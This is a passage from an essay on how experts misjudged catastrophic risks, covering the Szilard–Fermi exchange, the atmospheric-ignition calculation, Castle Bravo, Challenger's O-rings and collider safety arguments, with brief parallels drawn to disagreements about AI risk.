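Until then the evidence had favoured the doubters, and even Szilard had given up. But evidence against them could easily have turned up earlier. According to the Nuclear Museum, Enrico Fermi had earlier bombarded uranium under a thin sheet that happened to stop the fragments he would otherwise have seen. Paul Scherrer in Zurich did see fragments, from thorium, but thought his Geiger counter was faulty.

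Early in 1939 Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that chain reactions should be kept secret, because they might lead to bombs. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Pressed for a number, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

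The exchange now appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. The exchange makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. By Szilard's account, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently, had talked about it at a meeting in Washington, and was soon testing it. His doubt was also reasonable, since nobody had yet shown that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

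In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and a French team all found the neutrons, about two for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. This removed Fermi's main reason for doubt, but he did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942. One outcome can't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Fermi and Szilard disagreed more sharply about how to act on such a number. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and keep the work secret.

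### Bohr on separating uranium

Bohr gave the next reason for doubt in early 1939, when he worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A reactor can run on natural uranium if something like graphite slows the neutrons down, but a chain reaction that relies on slowed neutrons is too slow for an efficient bomb, which needs uranium rich in uranium-235. The two forms are hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, and laboratories had separated only minute quantities. Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, later recalled Bohr saying that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory.

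Bohr was right that separation would be extremely difficult, but he didn't know how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, estimated the critical mass (the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction) at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times their estimate. They were still right that a bomb was feasible, because a rich government could produce 50 kilograms.

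The United States separated uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in some of the largest factories ever built. Bohr had understood the physics and the scale of the work but misjudged what a government at war would pay for. His objection also didn't apply to plutonium, which reactors can make from uranium-238 and engineers can separate chemically. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

### Did their reasons conflict?

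The physicists contradicted one another very little. Rutherford and Einstein had the same reason for doubt. Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a bomb, while Bohr's doubt was about the difficulty of separating the uranium. Both doubts could be true, and Bohr's would still count against a bomb if Fermi's proved wrong.

Rutherford and Bohr contradict each other only if Rutherford meant that no nuclear process could ever release more energy than was put into it, since Bohr accepted in 1939 that pure uranium-235 could. But fission had been discovered by then, and it is consistent to change one's reasons when the evidence changes. Experts A and B in the first section, by contrast, give incompatible reasons at the same time and with the same evidence.

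When a person's reasons for a view change, their confidence in it should still change. A hypothetical physicist in 1938 might give a 10 per cent chance that some element can sustain a chain reaction and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that anyone could obtain enough of it for a bomb. The chance of a bomb would then be 1 per cent. If experiments showed that an element could sustain a chain reaction, the chance of a bomb would rise to 10 per cent. The physicist could still call a bomb unlikely, but a listener who heard only that word would not know that the risk had increased tenfold.

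### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, two leaders of the project, decided to continue while trying to quantify the risk. In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument against ignition in Los Alamos report LA-602. By then, atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the air, but physicists were considering far more powerful hydrogen bombs.

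The report compares the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose. Two fusing nitrogen nuclei can release 17.7 MeV. The hot air loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists chose assumptions that would overstate the danger. They assumed that every direct hit on a nucleus caused a reaction and that all the energy stayed in the air nearby. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees.

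They also argued that a bomb could not heat enough air to that temperature. A small pocket would lose its fast particles before they could pass on their energy, so the hot region would have to be more than 100 metres across. Even with no waste, heating it would take the energy from splitting more than a million kilograms of fission fuel, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split about one kilogram. If a reaction did start, light colliding with the hot electrons would carry away still more energy and should stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

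These later points are fallback arguments that could each prevent a disaster even if the physicists had misjudged the balance of gains and losses. They also checked whether steam from a heated ocean would add enough reactions to be dangerous, and found that it would not. They concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. According to Time, Hans Bethe, who had also worked on the bomb, told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

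In "The bomb—the end of the world?", a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance of disaster, and that the project was to go ahead only if the calculated risk was lower. Nautilus identifies the article, published some 17 years after the events, as the source of the figure, which people often misquote as Compton's estimate of the risk. LA-602 doesn't give a probability either. Its safety margin of 1.6 compares two amounts of energy, and turning it into a probability would require an estimate of how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake that large.

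### The Castle Bravo forecast

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, or 15 million tons of TNT. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the best guess was 6, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The designers had allowed for some error, but the yield was nearly double the top of that range.

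The bomb used a new solid fuel containing two forms of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, gives the standard explanation for the error, which is that the designers wrongly assumed the other form, lithium-7, would not react. Later accounts differ about what lithium-7 did, so the cause of the error is less certain than its size. Many describe it breaking up to make more tritium, while *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about a particle collider, describes it turning into lithium-6 and releasing extra neutrons.

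Fallout from the Castle Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the official history *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) put the number of islanders who received excessive doses at about 665. They call the test the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The yield was only partly to blame, because the wind also determines where fallout lands.

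### Why one calculation held and the other failed

The designers of Bravo needed an accurate estimate of the yield, and leaving one important reaction out of their model was enough to make the estimate badly wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only needed to show that the energy gained would stay below a limit, so where they were uncertain they could assume values that overstated the gain. An estimate of that kind can be badly wrong and still support the right conclusion, as long as its errors overstate the danger.

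A large enough mistake could still have broken the ignition argument. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the best guess. If nitrogen had released energy 2.5 times as fast as the report's already exaggerated rate, the gains would have exceeded the losses at the highest temperatures, where losses were only 1.6 times gains. The comparison is rough, since one number is for a whole bomb and the other is for a reaction in air. But it shows why the fallback arguments mattered, and why deliberately pessimistic assumptions don't remove the need to check whether an important process is missing.

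No later test ignited the atmosphere either, including a Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to observe a failure. The physical argument is a better reason to trust the conclusion.

### What stories about mistaken experts can show

People retell the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" because he turned out to be wrong, and they rarely retell dismissals that proved right. Suppose that scientists confidently dismissed 1,000 ideas in the last century. A writer could easily find ten striking mistakes whether 5 per cent or 50 per cent of those dismissals were wrong, so the ten examples would be almost no help in estimating the error rate. Estimating it requires collecting forecasts regardless of how they turned out, as "How often experts have misjudged new technologies" discusses.

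The same history contains hopes and fears that came to nothing. Beryllium did not sustain a chain reaction. In 1939 Fermi and Szilard believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain one, until the physicist George Placzek pointed out a flaw in their reasoning. Writers warning about overconfident sceptics have little reason to include these episodes.

Rutherford's mistake shows that the leading authority in a field can be wrong about what the field will make possible, but it can't show that today's AI sceptics are making the same mistake or that people who expect catastrophe are right.

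This history suggests asking whether an expert's reason covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Rutherford's reason covered only beams of charged particles, and Mitchell's doubts about systems trained on text also apply mainly to one way of building AI. Pessimists have the same problem if they think AI will be uncontrollable because today's control methods are poor, since somebody may invent better ones.

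## The Space Shuttle: a risk of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. It was the Shuttle program's 25th flight. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters and burned into the main fuel tank. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, whose members included the physicist Richard Feynman.

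Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, compares estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew on a flight. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by NASA's managers. Unlike Experts A and B in the first section, who agree on a verdict for conflicting reasons, these two groups disagreed by a factor of a thousand. Both could inspect the shuttle, and it flew often enough to show which group was closer.

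### Where the two figures came from

The clearest derivation of the engineers' figure comes from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. Feynman (1987) explained in a lecture that Ullian had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges, so that controllers could destroy it if it was about to fall on a city. Ullian counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, so Ullian settled on about 1 in 100.

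The managers told Ullian that the charges were unnecessary because the risk was 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman found no calculation behind the number. In a 1985 document, NASA officials objected that Ullian's data came from unmanned rockets, and wrote that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. That doesn't explain why the engineers' judgment was so different from theirs. The officials also cited a history of success, although they had declined to estimate the risk from past failures.

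Jones traces this attitude to the Moon programme in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Analysts had predicted such a high chance of a fatal accident that managers stopped the analysis to avoid alarming the public.

After the accident, Feynman visited the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters and main engines. He asked three engineers and a manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood, who had also trained as an engineer, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 per cent confident, then lowered that by 1 in 100,000.

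This small poll is weaker evidence than Ullian's count, because the accident may have made the engineers more pessimistic. Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the engines alone, Feynman's appendix reports failure estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. "The engineers' figure" of 1 in 100 is therefore at one end of a range of estimates.

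### Why surviving damage looked like safety

Each booster was built from steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, inspectors first found damage after the second flight, in 1981. Gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a ring about a quarter of an inch thick. As inspectors found more damaged rings, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, increased the amount of damage they called acceptable.

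Officials defended this by claiming a "safety factor of three". On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Feynman answered that if an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked. Nobody understood why the erosion was deeper on some flights than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next.

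Three months later, in April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, though the second ring held. The calculated maximum had been 0.090 inches, which assumed that the ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every flight that followed.

The second ring was supposed to be a fallback, but pressure made the joint open slightly, which could lift that ring off its seat. In December 1982, NASA therefore stopped classifying the joint as having a reliable backup. A flight review in February 1985 nevertheless accepted the damage, partly because of "redundancy".

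The damage was also becoming more common. NASA had raised the air pressure in a leak test, which blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. The share of flights with heat damage at the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent, and then to 88 per cent after NASA raised the pressure again. Anyone who said the Shuttle had flown with this problem before was overlooking the rise in damage.

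On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers looked at whether cold weather made the damage to the rings worse. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones was less than half of one per cent. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched, far colder than on any earlier flight.

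### Testing both figures against the flights

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in a loss, and that one flight doesn't affect another. The probability of exactly *k* losses in *n* flights is then given by the binomial formula:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* flights are lost. For one loss in 25 flights, it is 25. With the engineers' figure, the probability of that record is 25 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴, or 19.6 per cent. With the managers' figure, it is 25 × 0.00001 × 0.99999²⁴, or 0.025 per cent. Dividing the first probability by the second shows how strongly the record supports the engineers' figure over the managers'.

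| Record | Probability if the risk is 1 in 100,000 | Probability if the risk is 1 in 100 | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses in 24 flights | 99.98% | 78.6% | Managers, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 loss in 25 flights | 0.025% | 19.6% | Engineers, by 786 to 1 |
| 2 losses in 135 flights | 0.00009% | 23.8% | Engineers, by about 263,000 to 1 |

The last row covers the whole programme, including the loss of Columbia in 2003.

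Twenty-four successful flights give little reason to prefer the managers' estimate to the engineers'. The managers thought success almost certain, and the engineers' figure also implied a 79 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss. Each success multiplies the odds in the managers' favour by only 1.01, so it would take about 230 successes in a row to move even odds to 10 to 1. A single loss multiplies the odds in the engineers' favour by 1,000, because they thought a loss 1,000 times more likely than the managers did.

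Feynman compared the argument from earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. If a six-chamber revolver holds either one bullet or none, a single harmless pull of the trigger favours "no bullets" by 1.2 to 1. The Shuttle's first 24 flights favoured the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the estimate of 1 in 100 only slightly more strongly.

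How much a listener should change their mind also depends on how confident they were to begin with. Someone who gave the two figures equal chances should have been 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure after 24 flights, and about 0.1 per cent confident after Challenger was lost on the 25th. Someone who began 99 per cent confident in the managers' figure should have dropped to about 11 per cent after the loss.

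The managers' figure is not entirely certain. In a 1996 Los Angeles Times article, *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official gave the estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000. That fits the shuttle's record better than 1 in 100,000, but one loss in 25 flights is still 79 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and two losses in 135 flights are about 2,700 times as likely.

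### NASA's later estimate

These ratios compare only two estimates of the risk, and both could be too low. A risk of 1 in 10 gives a 19.9 per cent chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights, almost the same as a risk of 1 in 100 does. Challenger's loss therefore discredited the managers' figure but did not show that the engineers' figure was high enough.

By 2011 NASA thought the early flights had been riskier than even the engineers had estimated. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied a risk model based on 30 years of flights to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report quoted on collectSPACE, a space history website, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the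 next 16. By either account, the engineers' estimate was about ten times too low and the managers' about ten thousand times too low.

The retrospective figures also come from a model. If the risks were 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7 per cent, so either NASA was lucky or the model somewhat overstates the risk.

It also had the benefit of hindsight. When Benjamin and colleagues excluded what was learned from the two accidents, the estimate for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. A thorough analyst in 1981 could perhaps have reached a similar figure. One of the earlier analyses they list gave 1 in 35, though another gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They find that an early estimate for nuclear reactors similarly understated the risk, a subject covered in "How often experts have misjudged new technologies".

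Successful flights did little to make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents. In the late 1990s NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a rule against using Freon. More debris then hit the Shuttle and, according to Benjamin and colleagues, the total risk rose by about 80 per cent. A constant *p* is therefore only an approximation, but no plausible variation in *p* would make a figure of 1 in 100,000 credible.

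### Who deserved more trust before the accident

Somebody who could question both groups in 1985 had reasons to prefer the engineers without waiting for a loss.

The engineers were closer to the hardware. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had seen the evidence from the nozzle joint, warned in a memorandum that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and their own managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* says that the people who made the final decision did not know about that advice or that the engineers still opposed the launch. Senior NASA managers later told the commission that they had not known about the problem with cold.

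Working close to the hardware was not enough by itself for engineers to judge the risk well. When a test in 1977 showed the joint opening under pressure, Thiokol's engineers doubted that it mattered, while Marshall's engineers, who were one step further from the hardware, called the design unacceptable. Rocketdyne's engineers were the closest to the main engines and gave the lowest estimate of the risk of any engineers.

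The better reason for trusting the engineers' figure was that other people could check it. Anyone could recount Ullian's 121 failures or argue about which ones to leave out. Feynman's estimate for the engines could be checked too. In 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implied at least one surprise per engine every 500 missions. A critic who rejects the guess can redo the calculation with a different one. The managers' 1 in 100,000 came with no calculation to check, and testing could not have confirmed it because NASA could never have made enough flights.

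The managers were also under more pressure than the engineers to keep to the schedule and to satisfy Congress, which paid for the flights. Feynman thought they had exaggerated how often and how cheaply the Shuttle could fly, and then preferred not to hear about difficulties. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. Engineers felt the pressure too. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote to the company's project director, asking to close the file on the seals while his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he said he had been asked to do it. Having an interest in an answer does not make the answer false, and "Autumn 2026: how an outsider can judge experts who disagree about AI" discusses how much less to trust an answer for that reason.

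Feynman found that managers and engineers working on the Shuttle's flight software communicated well and had not relaxed their standards, so the trouble was not simply a conflict between the two groups. A separate team tested each program as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error as serious even though nothing had gone wrong in flight. No independent team like this examined the decision to launch Challenger. According to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the teleconference the night before the launch.

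### When a loss cannot settle the argument

NASA could lose a Shuttle, investigate and fly again, so the flight record eventually settled the dispute. For a catastrophe that would end human civilization, as for the ignition of the atmosphere, people can only consult a record in which it has not happened. If one AI expert puts the yearly risk of such a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, ten safe years are only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first.

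Near misses can provide stronger evidence if people agree beforehand on what counts as one. The burned O-rings were a warning because the design allowed for no burning, but officials discounted it by redefining how much burning was acceptable. AI experts who are confident of safety could likewise list now the test failures they would not expect to see, and not change the list if one occurs.

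## The Large Hadron Collider: allowing for a mistake in the safety argument

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, critics asked whether it might destroy the Earth. Physicists had to answer with calculations, as they had about igniting the atmosphere, because nobody could learn from a failure. Listeners then had to decide how far to trust a tiny probability when the argument for it might contain a mistake.

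One fear was that the LHC might make black holes far smaller than an atom. Under Einstein's theory, gravity between particles is too weak for that. But some physicists had speculated that space has extra dimensions and that gravity becomes strong at very short distances, which might let a collision produce such a black hole. If it lasted and stayed inside the Earth, it might absorb matter and grow.

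The other fear was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with the wrong properties might turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, until it had consumed the planet.

### Why a black hole should be harmless

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose energy by giving off particles, now called Hawking radiation. By his calculation, a microscopic black hole should vanish almost at once. In the CERN safety group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expected any black hole from the LHC to decay before it reached the detector walls. They conceded that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings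 and Mangano (2008) wrote that Hawking's original derivation relies on apparently invalid assumptions, though other physicists had reached the same result by different methods. They also argued more generally that if ordinary particles can combine into a black hole, quantum mechanics allows it to turn back into ordinary particles.

Suppose that black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years, and some carry far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them had struck with at least the energy of an LHC collision, while each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays had therefore already caused the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

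The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray instead hits a stationary particle, so whatever it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. An electrically charged black hole made this way would still stop inside the Earth or the Sun, but a neutral one could pass through both. The survival of the Earth and the Sun therefore doesn't prove that stable neutral black holes are harmless.

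Giddings and Mangano closed this gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. A black hole's growth rate depends on the distance at which extra-dimensional gravity gives way to ordinary gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the solar system's lifetime to seriously harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so if the distance were large enough to endanger the Earth, those white dwarfs would already be gone. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

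The cosmic-ray argument is needed only if black holes don't evaporate, and the dense-star argument only if those black holes are also neutral. The first two arguments also support each other, because a black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like Hawking radiation. If both processes occur, the black hole evaporates. If neither occurs, a black hole that starts with a charge keeps it, and the Earth's survival is again evidence of safety. The danger requires a black hole that loses its charge but doesn't evaporate, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows this.

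The arguments were more independent of each other than the people who made them. Mangano sat on the safety group and co-wrote the paper it relied on for its argument from dense stars, so the group's report and that paper are not independent checks. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN had presented its 2003 safety panel as independent but never made that claim for the 2008 group. Sokolov and Pshirkov later did a similar analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016). They also considered natural processes for making black holes that earlier work had left out.

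### A probability that assumes no mistake

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the physics supports such a figure, a listener shouldn't adopt it, because the chance that the physicists have made a mistake is far larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

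P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts' calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The listener still has to estimate P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if it is.

An argument can go wrong in its background theory, its model of the particular case, or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Castle Bravo's designers had the right theory but left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

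To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower limit because many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction.

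The error rate estimated from biomedical retractions is only a rough guide to collider physics, because the fields differ, some retractions are for misconduct, and few papers get as much attention as one about the end of the world. But counting the steps in an argument gives a similar answer. One analysis of strangelets needed about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

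In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who later spoke at the Munk Debate, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified a flaw in the collider safety arguments. The Earth's survival, like the record of nuclear tests, is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived a failure. They corrected for this and put the yearly risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹², but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that their correction contains "a fundamental error". The argument from white dwarfs avoids the original problem, because people would still be here to notice if old white dwarfs were missing.

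The effect of a possible flaw can be large. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed, so refining the calculation until the stated risk was one in a trillion would barely change the total.

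### What a second argument adds

Finding another argument helps much more. Suppose a second argument also gives a risk of one in a billion if it is sound, has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and is flawed independently of the first. The chance that both are flawed is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 1 in 100,000. If the risk in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one in a hundred million. Adding the second argument makes the estimated risk about 90 times smaller, even though that argument is ten times as likely to be flawed as the first.

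Most of this gain disappears if the arguments share a weakness. If a flaw in the first meant a 50 per cent chance of a flaw in the second, the second argument would only halve the risk, to about one in two million. Giddings and Mangano's arguments are probably partly independent. The ages of white dwarfs don't depend on whether Hawking was right. But the limits for the Earth and for the stars use closely related models of how a black hole absorbs matter, so one mistake could affect both.

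When two reasons for safety are incompatible, their chances of error can't be multiplied. Suppose one physicist says the LHC will make black holes that will evaporate, another says it can't make any, and each is 99 per cent sure. They can't both be right, so the chances that each is wrong must add up to at least 100 per cent. A listener therefore can't multiply two 1 per cent chances of error and call the danger 1 in 10,000. If the listener thinks the first physicist has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second 35 per cent, there is a 5 per cent chance that both are wrong, in which case black holes form and don't evaporate.

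The second physicist would have provided a fallback by saying that black holes would grow too slowly to matter even if they formed and lasted. If that argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, it would cut the 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Expert B's claim that no powerful AI is coming resembles the second physicist's original claim, which provided no fallback.

### Kent's criticism of the earlier assessments

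Physicists had already argued about small risks before an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), opened at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The strangelet would also need a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei would repel a positive one. They thought every condition unlikely. As further evidence, they noted that cosmic rays had caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon without destroying it.

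Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, a CERN panel, reasoned that dangerous strangelets made in space would end up in stars and make them explode. They estimated from the number of exploding stars that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that RHIC would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that an equivalent chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000 expected deaths. British rules for radioactive waste limited the yearly risk of events that would typically kill only a few people to one in a million. Kent calculated that, by the same standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have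 to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, even without counting future generations.

Some of the reassurances were wrong. The CERN panel wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At the highest risk their limit allowed, a run that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven group at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it. Kent's published paper mistakenly doubled the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, and he didn't correct it until 2015.

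De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. This is a poor answer, since people routinely weigh harms by their probability. A better answer is that the true risk could be anywhere below an upper limit, including zero, and Kent agreed that it was zero if current theory was correct. Jaffe and colleagues also relied on theory, and objected that no limit is possible if critics can assume arbitrarily bad physics. But Kent was right to dispute the narrower claim that the limits were reassuring on their own.

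Kent (2000) warned that the astronomical limits are not independent of the theory, because they rely on theory too. This casts doubt on whether the two together could reassure people more than either could alone. Playing devil's advocate, Kent gave examples in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. The Moon's survival proves little if collisions between gold nuclei, which RHIC would use, produce strangelets but collisions between iron nuclei don't. The limit from exploding stars fails if strangelets last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before they reach a star.

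Later evidence made the first of these loopholes less plausible. Ellis and colleagues reported that RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are similar to iron, and that the same model described the results for both copper and gold. They also argued that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, partly because its collisions would be at least as hot, and heat breaks strangelets apart.

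### Can the formula justify any number?

An obvious objection to Ord and colleagues' formula is that somebody has to guess the risk if the argument is flawed. The table varies only this guess, keeping the stated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
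| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A critic and a supporter of the collider could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same report. The LHC's years without visible harm don't show which of them is right, because that outcome was very likely in every row of the table. Also, in some of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios, a stable black hole could take tens of thousands of years to damage the Earth.

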